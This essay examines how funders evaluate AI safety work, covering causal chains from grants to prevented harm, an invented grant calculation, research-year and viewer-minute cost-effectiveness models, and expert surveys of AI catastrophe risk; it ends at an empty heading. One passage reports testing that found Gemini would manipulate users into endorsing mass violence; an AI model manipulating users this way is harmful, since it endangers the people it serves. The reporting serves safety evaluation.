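# Evaluating the causal case for AI safety interventions when the harms they target are rare and unobserved

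## How spending on AI safety is supposed to prevent harm

AI safety is the research, engineering and policy work that aims to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. Charitable foundations, governments and AI companies fund it. *Navigating Transformative AI*, by the American funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), describes a programme that has made more than 570 grants for technical research, policy work and the training of new researchers. The programme's stated aim is to reduce the risk of global catastrophe. The British government's AI Security Institute and its partners have put together £27 million for research on making AI systems do what people intend. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of it, and the first 60 grants were selected from more than 800 applications.

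Spending on AI safety is meant to prevent harm indirectly, through a sequence of steps. The money pays for work, the work changes something about AI models or the people who build and govern them, and that change makes a harm less likely. Evaluators of public policy have standard terms for such sequences, which the UK government's guide to evaluation, the *Magenta Book* (2026), sets out. Inputs are the money and staff that a funder commits. Activities are the work done with them, and outputs are what the work directly produces, such as papers, graduates or a safeguard. An outcome is a change in the world that follows from an output, such as a developer delaying a release. The target harm, at the end of the sequence, is the event that the intervention is meant to prevent. The whole sequence is the causal chain, and each step is a link.

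A theory of change is a written statement of the causal chain from an intervention to its intended effect, including the assumptions behind each link. The UK government also recommends listing all the reasons each step might fail. AI safety funders ask applicants for something similar. The ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process* lists a clear theory of change as its first criterion, although the fund will back a vaguer case that looks good enough. Its managers score each application from -5 to +5 and approve those with an average above a threshold of roughly 2.5 to 3. AISI staff worked with shortlisted applicants to sharpen their theories of change before choosing among them. These assessments take place before the grants are made, so a high score reflects how plausible the chain looked to informed people and can't show whether the intervention worked.

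### Two chains in practice

Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) gives a good example of how a grant is supposed to prevent harm. Founders Pledge, a charity that directs entrepreneurs' giving, gave $500,000 to FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that tests AI models, to pay for tests of whether models will manipulate their users. The tests go to the EU AI Office, a regulator that was due to gain binding powers over the most capable models on 2 August 2026. If the tests are usable, the Office can enforce the manipulation standards under the EU's AI Act, which gives developers a reason to make models that refuse to manipulate users. Presumably, fewer people then come to endorse or commit violence at a model's urging.

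Founders Pledge supports this chain with an earlier episode. FAR.AI had found that Google's Gemini would manipulate users into endorsing mass violence, even though it refused the same request when a tester put it directly. After FAR.AI disclosed this, Google built its own manipulation tests and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. This is unusually good evidence for the middle of a causal chain, because the developer is named and the change was measured. But the change came from FAR.AI's earlier work, not from the new grant. Nobody knows how many people Gemini would have persuaded, either. The compliance rate is an intermediate measure, which researchers take partway along the chain and use in place of the target harm.

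The test's effect also depends on what Google would have done without it. An intervention's effect is the difference between what happened and the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the intervention. By Founders Pledge's own account, Google was the only major developer to track manipulation formally in its published safety framework. Because Google was already watching for the problem, it might have found it unaided some months later, in which case the test only sped up the discovery by those months.

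A grant's effect depends on what would have happened without it. Campos and Schiff illustrate this in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, a handbook chapter on the field's funders, with a hypothetical researcher named Alice. If ten other teams are pursuing the same line of research, Alice's grant may achieve little, because one of them would probably have reached her results. They also discuss a real case, Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI. Critics hold that the money helped OpenAI succeed, which sped up AI progress and raised the risk. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere, and that the grant may have given Open Philanthropy some say over OpenAI's approach to safety. Because nobody can observe what would have happened without the grant, the two sides cannot settle even whether it did good or harm.

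Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, is unusual among developers in having published a theory of change and then assessed it. It did this when it released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The original policy, from September 2023, required stricter safeguards for any model that crossed a set capability level. Anthropic had hoped that this would work through four mechanisms. The policy would force its staff to treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model. Rival companies would adopt similar policies. Capability thresholds would give everyone a common point at which to agree that a risk had arrived. And by the time the required safeguards were too demanding for one company, governments would be ready to coordinate them.

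Anthropic judges that the first two mechanisms largely worked. It built better filters to block content about chemical and biological weapons, and put the stricter safeguards into force in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the original announcement. The other two mechanisms mostly failed. Models came close to the thresholds without clearly crossing them, so the case for collective action was weak, and governments moved slowly. Anthropic has kept revising the policy, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July.

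Anthropic deserves credit for including failures on the list, but every success on it is an output or an outcome, not a prevented harm. The claim that Anthropic influenced its rivals rests on their policies having come later, and the same public pressure might have led them to write those policies anyway. Anthropic also judged its own successes and failures. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research institute GovAI, similarly says that the revised policy's new public reports are valuable but still rely largely on what the company chooses to report about itself.

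### Infrequent, hard to measure, never observed

The usual way to find out whether an intervention works is to compare people or places that received it with similar ones that did not. The UK government lists conditions that make this less feasible: a small expected effect, a distant relationship between intervention and outcome, samples that are too small, and no equivalent comparison group. AI safety work can meet all of these conditions at once, but for different reasons. People who say that catastrophic risk "can't be measured" often treat three difficulties as one, although they call for different responses.

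When a harm is infrequent, there are few events from which to judge whether a safeguard works. If a harm strikes on average one year in twenty and a safeguard halves its frequency, the chance of ten years in a row without the harm is about 60% without the safeguard and about 78% with it. Ten such years are therefore likely either way. Data from more years or more places would solve this problem for a stable technology, but AI models change within months, so the tenth year of a record describes different systems from the first.

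A harm can also be common and still be hard to measure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes the use of AI for scams, fraud and blackmail as well documented, but says systematic data on its prevalence and severity remain limited. The funder of a safeguard against fraud might have thousands of cases and no way to tell whether the total had fallen. Better measurement would help, but measurement can lag behind the models. Anthropic reports that its models pass most of the quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them does not show that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

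Some of the harms that AI safety spending targets have never happened. Investigators know from past cases how an infrequent harm, such as an airliner crash, comes about, but the causal steps leading to an unobserved harm are conjecture. An evaluator has no starting rate from which to measure a reduction, and cannot be sure that the safeguard would interrupt any of the steps leading to the harm. Better measurement tools help little when there is no known case to check them against. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, evidence on risks from future AI capabilities comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theoretical analysis. Waiting for more data is also a poor plan, particularly for human extinction, which could happen only once and would leave nobody to use the data.

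Campos and Schiff argue that because catastrophes are rare or unique, funders have few or no cases from which to learn which strategies succeed. If no catastrophe comes, nobody can tell which intervention prevented it, or whether any did. Funders therefore rely on indirect indicators, which they choose according to their prior views about where the danger lies, so two funders who both value evidence can disagree about whether the same project helped. Campos and Schiff contrast this with the environmental movement, which can track carbon dioxide emissions, water quality and wildlife diversity. They also mention Lightcone Infrastructure, an organisation central to the field, which closed one of its core programmes because of serious doubts about whether its effect had been good or bad. This was a form of learning, but it came from reconsidering an argument rather than from measuring a result.

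The gap extends beyond philanthropy. According to the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), it is often uncertain how well current measures prevent harm. When a comparison group isn't feasible, the UK government suggests theory-based evaluation, in which the evaluator tests each link of the causal chain separately and tries to rule out other explanations. This does not usually produce a single estimate of the effect, so funders who want one have to assign a probability to every link and multiply the probabilities.

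### An invented $2 million grant

The following example and all its numbers are invented. A funder gives a team $2 million to build a new test for dangerous behaviour in AI models. For the grant to prevent the target harm, five things have to go right.

| Link | Probability, given the links before it | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| The test is valid: it detects the behaviour it claims to detect | 0.6 | 0.6 |
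| A developer adopts it | 0.3 | 0.18 |
| It catches a danger that other tests miss | 0.05 | 0.009 |
| The developer acts on the result | 0.5 | 0.0045 |
| The action prevents the harm | 0.4 | 0.0018 |

The product, 0.0018, applies only if a dangerous model arises. If the chance of that is 5%, the grant lowers the probability of the harm by 0.05 × 0.0018 = 0.00009, or about 1 in 11,000. Whether that reduction is worth $2 million depends on how severe the harm would be.

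Small errors in the links compound when the links are multiplied. Suppose the funder overstates each of the five links by half, writing 0.9, 0.45, 0.075, 0.75 and 0.6. Few of these values would seem unreasonable to a colleague, but their product is about 0.0137, which is 7.6 (1.5⁵) times the original. A colleague who sets each link at two thirds of its original value gets a result 7.6 times too small, so the two estimates differ by a factor of almost 58. There is some reason to expect errors on the hopeful side. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in a passage that Farnam Street reproduces, observed that people tend to overestimate the chance that every one of a series of events will occur, and are therefore too optimistic about plans.

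Each probability must also be conditional on the links before it:

P(all five) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × P(4 | 1, 2, 3) × P(5 | 1, 2, 3, 4)

where the vertical bar means "given". This is easy to get wrong. The figure of 0.5 for the fourth link is not how often developers in general act on safety tests. It is how often a developer acts after adopting this test and seeing it raise an alarm that every other test missed. A developer that chose to adopt the test probably takes its results seriously, but a lone alarm is also easy to dismiss. The second link hides a similar trap, because the developer that adopts the test has to be the one that ends up with the dangerous model. If careful companies adopt new tests and a careless one builds the dangerous model, 0.3 is too high. At 0.1, the whole product falls to a third.

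Most of the counterfactual is in the third link, in the words "that other tests miss". Without those words, the funder might reasonably write 0.5 where the table has 0.05. The grant would then look ten times better, because the funder would be crediting it with what existing tests would have caught.

One objection to this method is that it makes almost any project look futile, because multiplying enough links together drives the product towards zero. The objection has some merit, since a chain counts only one route to the result and real projects often have several. For example, if no developer would volunteer to run a test, a regulator might require it, as the EU AI Office could with FAR.AI's work. Evaluators can correct for this by writing down the other routes and adding them, taking care not to count the same success twice.

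The calculation should then also include the ways the grant could cause harm. In the example, the test has a 0.4 chance of being invalid. If developers are as likely to adopt an invalid test as a valid one, the chance that an invalid test is used is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. If false reassurance from the test lets through an otherwise preventable harm in 1.5% of those cases, the expected loss is 0.12 × 0.015 = 0.0018, which cancels the grant's benefit. The ARM Fund has a similar concern and tries to screen out work that could make dangerous AI look safe.

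Only the first two links can be observed within a year or two. Researchers can check whether the test predicts how models behave elsewhere, and anyone can see whether developers use it. The other three can be observed only if a dangerous model arrives, and in this example there is a 95% chance that none ever does. If the first two both turned out well, the funder could replace 0.6 and 0.3 with 1, which would raise the product from 0.0018 to 0.01, but that figure would still be based entirely on judgement.

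Different kinds of evidence therefore bear on different parts of the chain. Experiments on people and models mainly address the first link, whether a test or safeguard does what its makers claim. Case histories help with the second and fourth links because they can show that a developer adopted a measure and, as with Gemini, that it acted on an earlier finding. For programmes that train people, surveys and comparison groups cover the early steps from money to careers. For the third link, researchers can run rival tests on the same models and use records without failures to estimate an upper limit on how often a danger is missed. Incidents and near misses, in which some of the steps towards a harm occurred but the harm did not, bear on the third and fourth links and sometimes on the fifth. Safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use, are most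 useful for the fifth link. Expert judgement and numerical models have to fill the remaining gaps, including nearly everything about the last link and the 5% chance that a dangerous model arises at all.

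## Cost-effectiveness models that count research years or viewing time

Some evaluators count an intermediate outcome to avoid guessing at the last links of the causal chain. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, publishes estimates of what its recommended charities spend to save a life, roughly $3,000 to $5,500. An evaluator of AI safety has no count of lives saved, and must either guess the missing probabilities or pick an intermediate measure and compare how much of it each programme produces per dollar. Longview Philanthropy, which advises people who want to give more than $100,000 a year to AI safety, relies partly on private cost-effectiveness estimates, as one of its staff wrote in *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* (2025), an online discussion.

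In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published an unusually detailed model that measures programmes in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). Estimating how much each programme lowers the probability of an existential catastrophe would have made very different programmes comparable, but the Center decided that this would require strong assumptions about how research improves safety. Organisers can more easily find out how many participants become researchers and what they work on, and they can correct course sooner.

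The drawback is that QARYs exclude work by politicians, lobbyists and military leaders, so the model can't compare a summer course with a campaign for a new law. The Center suggests setting an exchange rate between QARYs and other goals, but setting that rate requires the kind of assumption that QARYs were supposed to avoid.

### What goes into a research year

One QARY is a year of work (2,000 hours) by a research scientist of average ability among machine learning researchers. The scientist works today, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how to make models withstand inputs designed to fool them. The Center weights an hour of any other work by how many hours of this work it would give up to get it. It values an hour of a professor's work at ten hours of a scientist's, and an hour of an engineer's or PhD student's work at a tenth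 of an hour of a scientist's. It rates research on trojans, hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off in a model, as ten times as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness.

For each participant, the model adds up weighted research over the sixty years after the programme starts:

QARYs per participant = S × A × ∫₀⁶⁰ h(t) × r(t) × p(t) × d(t) × k(t) dt

Here S is the weight for the type of researcher and A is ability. The other terms change over time: h is the share of a full working year spent on research, r is the relevance of the topic, p is productivity compared with the person's peak, d is the discount on later research, and k is the probability that the person still works in AI.

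The Center runs this calculation twice, once with the programme and once for the counterfactual without it, and the difference is the benefit.

The Center illustrates the arithmetic with an invented programme that spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates. Each graduates in two years and has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist, which the model treats as 0.02 of a scientist. Those who become scientists work on adversarial robustness until year 60. Without the programme, they would have worked on topics irrelevant to safety. The Center sets every other term to 1.

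- With the programme: 0.02 × (60 − 2) = 1.16 QARYs per student
- Without it: 0
- Benefit: 10 × 1.16 = 11.6 QARYs
- Cost-effectiveness: 11.6 ÷ 0.2 = 58 QARYs per $1 million

This result depends heavily on the zero in the second line. If half of the students would have found relevant topics without help, the score would fall to 29.

### The Atlas Fellowship, stage by stage

The Center applied the model to four student programmes. The Atlas Fellowship gave selected high school students a scholarship and a ten-day residential course, mostly on reasoning skills, with some AI safety. MLSS was the Center's own summer course in machine learning safety for undergraduates, since discontinued. The other two were an AI safety student group at a top university and a scheme that gave undergraduates research stipends. The Center started from the assumptions of the simple example and replaced them a few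 at a time. The table gives QARYs per $1 million after each stage.

| Assumptions added | Atlas | MLSS | Student group | Stipends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real costs and number of students | 15 | 190 | 520 | 560 |
| Chances of a research career, type of researcher | 39 | 270 | 470 | 2,600 |
| Ability and relevance of topic | 340 | 1,000 | 2,800 | 18,000 |
| Productivity, leaving AI, discount on later research | 4.7 | 19 | 140 | 340 |

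Atlas starts at 15, far below the simple example's 58, because it was expensive. Its budget was $9 million, and the figures imply a little over 110 students at about $80,000 each. Stipends cost about $2,000 per student.

The rise to 39 comes from replacing the flat 2% chance of a research career with estimates for each programme, and from counting a future professor as ten scientists. Atlas's organisers were too busy to discuss the inputs, so the Center's modellers leaned towards optimistic estimates for Atlas wherever they were very unsure, and assumed that Atlas students who skip a PhD had much better research prospects than students in the other programmes.

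The next step, from 39 to 340, is almost entirely due to relevance. The Center put the average ability of Atlas students at about 1.1, which alone would raise the score only from 39 to about 43. The rest of the increase comes from the Center's view that Atlas would steer students towards much more valuable topics than they would otherwise have chosen. The last step divides the score by about 70, because Atlas students are teenagers who will do most of their research many years from now.

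The four programmes rank in the same order in every row. Costs and student numbers alone put the stipends first and Atlas last. The more disputable assumptions only widen or narrow the gaps, so a funder who distrusted all of them would still learn that Atlas was expensive per student. Atlas also had aims beyond technical safety research, which the model does not count.

### The discount on later research

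The Center values research done a year from now at 20% less than research done today. It reasons that new research fields often grow exponentially, so early work is scarce and can influence everyone who joins later. The Center thinks interpretability, the study of the internal workings of AI models, might now have 20% more researchers if it had begun a year earlier. It also considers a 30% discount plausible. Others might argue that the most useful safety work needs more advanced models to study, in which case later research is worth more than research today.

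Applied on its own to the simple example, the 20% discount shrinks 58 years of research to the equivalent of less than three:

∫₂⁶⁰ 0.8ᵗ dt ≈ 2.9

The score falls with it, from 58 QARYs per $1 million to about 2.9. Starting four years later would cut the remaining score by 59%, so a programme for teenagers loses more of its score than one for PhD students.

The Center for AI Safety compares its own view with the opposite one over eight years, about the time a student halfway through a degree needs to finish a PhD. The Center discounts research by 20% a year, so one research year today is worth about six in eight years' time (1 ÷ 0.8⁸). If research instead became 20% more valuable each year, a research year today would be worth only 0.23 of one in eight years' time (1 ÷ 1.2⁸). The two valuations differ by a factor of about 26, and no data from the programmes could settle which is right.

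When the Center varied the discount, the ranking of the student programmes mostly stayed the same, except that the student group ranked first at very high discounts and joint last at very low ones, because some of its members were already doing PhDs. The choice between funding students and funding working researchers depends more on the discount, since a high discount favours people who can do the research now.

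A more recent model, Hazem's *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* (2026), assumes that a safety researcher's useful career ends when AI reaches roughly human-level general ability. A student who graduates in 2029 then has about 3.6 working years, or 1.7 after an adjustment for inexperience. The model then estimates the effect on catastrophe risk. Six weeks after publication, Hazem posted a correction. The January 2026 forecast cited for the arrival of such AI does not exist, and the forecasting group credited with a 0.75% chance of catastrophe had put it at 25%. Hazem added that other numbers were probably wrong too, and now endorses the post only as a demonstration of sceptical assumptions.

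### Where the inputs came from

The Center for AI Safety's modellers described their assumptions as first-pass guesses, most of them filled in second-hand after a moment's thought and then adjusted for consistency. They had surveyed people who run such programmes, but the discount rate and the weights for ability and relevance reflect the Center's own views, and it says other organisations may use different values.

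Readers found it hard to tell the guesses from the data. One asked which critical inputs came from the Center's own views and which came from evidence the programmes had gathered, such as feedback surveys. That reader also asked how the modellers had arrived at the differences in ability.

Another was puzzled by a benchmark in which one year's funding for a single talented scientist produces 84 QARYs. The answer was that the Center had assumed a scientist ten times as able as the average, moving from an irrelevant topic to one with a relevance of ten. Multiplying the two tens gives 100, which the discount and a small adjustment for productivity reduce to 84. The result therefore depends almost entirely on two numbers that are both judgements.

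Guesses matter even more when a programme is cheap. The Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) covers events for working researchers, including a social gathering at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. The gathering cost $5,200, or about $15 per person, and scored 29,000 QARYs per $1 million, about 170 times the score for funding the talented scientist.

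The social gathering's benefit comes entirely from an assumption that attendees will do very slightly more relevant research afterwards. For the Center for AI Safety's events in general, the assumed long-term change was 0.05 to 0.1 on a scale where adversarial robustness is 1 and trojans research is 10. A follow-up survey of a few hundred guests could hardly detect a change that small, and if the change were zero, the score would be zero too. The Center does not conclude that it should stop running workshops and prizes, partly because a social gathering is hard to scale up.

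The Center for AI Safety estimates that a student programme's benefit could differ a thousandfold between two plausible views of which topics matter. The model is also most useful in practice on this question. The Center concluded that organisers should track what participants work on before and after a programme, and should aim prizes at the most important topics. An organiser who looked only at attendance might have missed both recommendations.

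### Minutes of viewing per dollar

Viewing time is easier to count than research years. Abramovitch and Austin (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, rated channels that explain AI risk to the public, as a first step towards a GiveWell for AI safety. Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute:

Quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

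Qa is the quality of the audience. It is 1 for a person picked at random from the world's population and higher for someone influential or at a turning point in their career. Qf is how well a video conveys an important message, compared with the average video by Robert Miles, who has made AI safety videos for about ten years. Qm runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the message matches what the evaluator wants people to hear. The authors expect Qa to lie between 0.1 and 100 and Qf between 0.01 and 10. Those two ranges alone allow scores for the same viewing time to differ by a factor of a million.

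Abramovitch and Austin estimated raw viewing minutes from YouTube view counts and video lengths, which they collected with a script. They assumed that people watch a third of each video unless the creator supplied better data. They included creators' unpaid time in the costs, at market rates, and subtracted advertising and sponsorship income.

The estimate for good channels was 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. Paying people the world's average wage to watch would buy about 10 minutes per dollar, and a Super Bowl advertisement would buy about 24 after an adjustment for its American audience. AI Species and Cognitive Revolution, two channels that earn money from their content, were among the best. Rational Animations had the most views but ranked eighth because it had spent about $4.4 million, more than all the others combined.

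Within days, Michaël Trazzi, who posts short clips on TikTok, replied that the authors had his viewing time wrong by a factor of ten. Abramovitch defended the cost figure and thought it should be slightly higher, because Trazzi had worked unpaid for several weeks before receiving a grant. Using that higher cost, Trazzi still calculated 160 unadjusted minutes per dollar, compared with the authors' 18.

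Miles calculated that they had understated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of 12.5 to 14.8, because they had overstated his funding and left out his many videos for another channel, Computerphile. Austin answered that the cost was meant to include income Miles had given up. Even if that is right, counting the missing videos would alone raise his score about fourfold. Austin was more confident in the rankings than in the value of a single minute, but errors this large could reorder a list whose top channels' scores differ by a factor of two.

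The choice of unit also affects the ranking. Michael Dickens, another reader, suspected that a viewer's hundredth minute matters far less than the first, and re-ranked the channels by views per dollar. Trazzi's TikTok clips then came first by a wide margin. When Dickens used the geometric mean of views and minutes, the clips dropped to fifth and AI in Context, a channel run by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, came first. Abramovitch replied that people rarely act on a one-minute clip, and that value rises almost in proportion to time watched. Neither had data on how viewers respond to videos of different lengths.

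### Watching is not acting

A reader called lilly made a more basic objection. Health economists count years of healthy life, which matter in themselves, but a minute of viewing matters only if it leads to something else. Viewer-minutes are therefore more like the number of bed nets a charity hands out than the number of malaria cases it prevents. The comparison is apt but too favorable to viewer-minutes, because trials have shown that bed nets prevent malaria and nobody has an equivalent result for videos.

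Abramovitch largely accepted the point. He wrote that funders are trying to buy engagement, career changes, and protests or letters to governments, and that viewing time is an imperfect proxy for these. His evidence that the proxy is usable was anecdotal. He had asked about 50 people which AI safety creators they watched. All of them mentioned Miles first, and three said that they worked in AI safety because of his videos. Because of these answers, Miles's audience received a weight of 12 and the audience of Rational Animations only 4. But Abramovitch found most of the 50 at two San Francisco gatherings popular with people interested in AI, and conceded that this biased the sample. A survey of people already in or near the field provides little information about the millions who watched a video and did nothing.

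Ranking videos by the actions they prompt per dollar might give very different results from ranking them by minutes watched. Trazzi pointed to a video by a small channel, Siliconversations, that urged viewers to email their political representatives. It led to about 2,000 emails from 80,000 views, a rate of 2.5%. According to Trazzi, a Rational Animations video made with the same campaign group drew about 18 times as many views but far fewer emails. Counting emails would, however, miss a viewer who changes career three years later.

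The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns through the press, said his group surveyed people before and after they saw its media coverage. On average, 22% came to regard AI as an existential risk and still did so later. This measures belief, which is closer to an outcome than viewing is, but people who change their beliefs may not act on them.

80,000 Hours (2025) acknowledged the same gap in a review of its first two long videos, which cost $0.11 and $0.39 per hour watched, including staff time. The charity guessed that an hour of watching is worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading its website. The cheaper video therefore costs between $0.33 and $33 for the equivalent of one hour of reading. 80,000 Hours considers even the upper end competitive with its other programmes, but says it lacks good data on who is watching or whether the videos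 change what viewers do. When asked what the videos were meant to achieve, the head of the project said the team had not yet settled on a final measure and so did not know how much impact it was having.

Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* cites about 120 viewer-minutes per dollar to support a plan to pay twenty new creators for three months. That figure is an average over established channels and mostly excludes channels that failed to find an audience. Abramovitch and Austin had warned that they measured average, not marginal, cost-effectiveness, and that their results should not cause large shifts in funding.

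### What a research year is worth

If each QARY lowers the probability of a catastrophe by an unknown amount v, then $1 million lowers it by 340v when spent on the undergraduate stipends and by 4.7v when spent on the Atlas Fellowship. The stipends' effect is about 72 times as large whatever v is, so a funder who has already decided to train researchers can compare the two programs without knowing v. The same holds for two channels with similar audiences and messages.

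The cancellation fails when the funder is choosing between training researchers and lobbying for a law, or deciding whether to spend the money at all. It also requires v to be positive. One critic of Hazem's model argued that much past safety research did harm, because it made AI easier to sell and so sped up its development. If that were true of the research these programmes produce, the programme at the top of the table would have the same QARY score but do the most damage per dollar.

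These models also depend on assumptions about how much harm the work prevents, more than their units suggest. Rating trojans research as ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness roughly amounts to claiming that a year of it prevents ten times as much harm. Qm in the YouTube formula involves a similar judgment. In Abramovitch's example, an evaluator gives a video calling for a pause in AI development half the weight of one urging viewers to take up safety careers. An evaluator with the opposite priorities could reverse the ranking while accepting the same view counts. This is useful because it shows the two evaluators that their disagreement is about what reduces risk.

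Follow-up surveys can replace some of the guesses about careers, and campaigners can count emails. But nobody can estimate v from records of careers or viewing, so it has to come from a model of the catastrophe.

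## Models that estimate the reduction in catastrophe risk

Most models of how far a project lowers the probability of a catastrophe take the same form:

Benefit per dollar = baseline risk × share of the risk removed × value of what is saved ÷ cost

The baseline risk is the probability of the catastrophe without the project. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of human extinction is 5% and that a $1 million project reduces that risk by one part in 100,000. With 8 billion people alive, the project saves an expected 0.05 × 0.00001 × 8 billion = 4,000 lives at $250 each, less than a tenth of GiveWell's figure for its top charities. An expected value is the sum of the possible results, each multiplied by its probability, and the project almost certainly saves nobody. If the baseline is 0.38% instead, the expected number falls to 304 lives at about $3,300 each, and the project loses its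 advantage over those charities.

When a funder compares two projects that target the same catastrophe, the baseline risk and the value saved cancel out, but comparing AI safety with another cause requires all four numbers. Both comparisons therefore depend on the share of the risk removed, the number with the least evidence.

### Surveys and forecasts of an AI catastrophe

There are no past human extinctions to count, so the baseline risk in these models usually comes from asking people for estimates. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. Each researcher got one of three versions of a question about human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% among those asked how likely future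 AI advances were to cause this, 5% among those asked how likely they were to cause it within 100 years, and 10% among those asked how likely human inability to control advanced AI was to cause it.

Those medians are inconsistent. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI overall. But the groups disagreed less than the medians suggest. On the general question, 47% of respondents gave at least 10%, compared with 51% on the loss-of-control question. Because people favour round numbers, the median jumps from 5% to 10% once that share passes half.

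The same thing probably happened in the newest round, which the organisers ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the analysis covers 1,580 researchers, and their median answer to the general question was 10%, double the 2023 figure. The mean rose much less, from 16.2% to 18.3%. Across all three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, so the median probably doubled because a small shift in opinion took that share just past half.

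The choice between the median and the mean affects the estimate more than the change between survey rounds does. A funder who thinks each respondent is equally likely to be right should multiply by the mean, which in 2023 was about three times the median. However, the mean depends heavily on a minority of respondents who gave very high answers.

About 15% of the researchers contacted took part in 2023 and 10% in 2024, which raises the suspicion that worried people were more likely to reply. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's organiser gives good reasons to doubt that this explains the result. The 2023 invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median of 5%. By contrast, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5%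 on a nearly identical question from a self-selected Harvard audience. The researcher survey may be biased in the opposite direction, since its organisers think it underrepresents staff at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the venues it draws on.

Forecasting tournaments have produced lower estimates. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 specialists and superforecasters, the latter being people with strong records of predicting real events. Grace and colleagues report that the median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, the median AI expert at 3%, and the median specialist in existential risk at 4.75%. The group of AI experts was small, and the 95% confidence interval for their median runs from 0.49% to 10%, so the eightfold gap between them and the superforecasters is only approximate.

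Discussion did little to narrow the disagreement. Superforecasters and experts mostly kept to their positions in the tournament, although its organisers had hoped that people with opposing views would persuade each other. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a smaller project in which 22 people who disagreed worked together on the question. The concerned group put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. The formula's estimate of any project's benefit is about 170 times larger with the concerned group's figure than with the sceptical group's.

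The form of the question can matter even more. The tournament's researchers also told one group of respondents the odds of some rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". Their answers were nearly six orders of magnitude lower. AI Impacts replies that researchers have seen this effect only once, and that survey respondents who have thought hard about advanced AI give similar or somewhat higher risks than the rest. That makes a median of 5% somewhat more credible, but it's hard to trust the estimate to a second significant figure.

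The newest forecasts come from a standing panel of 339 experts that Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues set up to collect monthly predictions (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's forecasts from May and June 2026. It defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert puts the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and at 10% if it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work.

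| Group | Date | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | October 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no time limit | 5% |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | The same | 10% |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | More than 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% |
| AI experts | 2022 | The same | 12% |
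| Expert panel, slow AI progress | May–June 2026 | The same | 2% |
| Expert panel, rapid AI progress | May–June 2026 | The same | 10% |

In 2022, AI experts thought a catastrophe was four times as likely as extinction, and superforecasters thought it was nearly six times as likely. An evaluator who multiplies the probability of catastrophe by the world's population therefore overstates expected deaths several times over.

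The 10% figure is especially easy to misuse because it now appears in different claims. Evan Hubinger, who works on aligning AI with human values at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). His claim is far stronger than the researchers' 10%, which has no deadline and includes disempowerment. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, called 10% within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" but added "Nobody knows how to estimate it", as International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports.

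*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds. The 272 participants judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to turn catastrophic if business continues as usual. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the estimates cover five years, and "catastrophic" means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. Under this definition, one very expensive cyberattack could count as a catastrophe.

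Language models also give this answer. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 of them the general question the researchers had answered. The median was 10%, and 90% of the models' answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, while 90% of the researchers' answers fell between 0% and 70%. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating published polls, so an evaluator who consults several chatbots is likely to be counting the same surveys again.

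### What a good forecasting record can show

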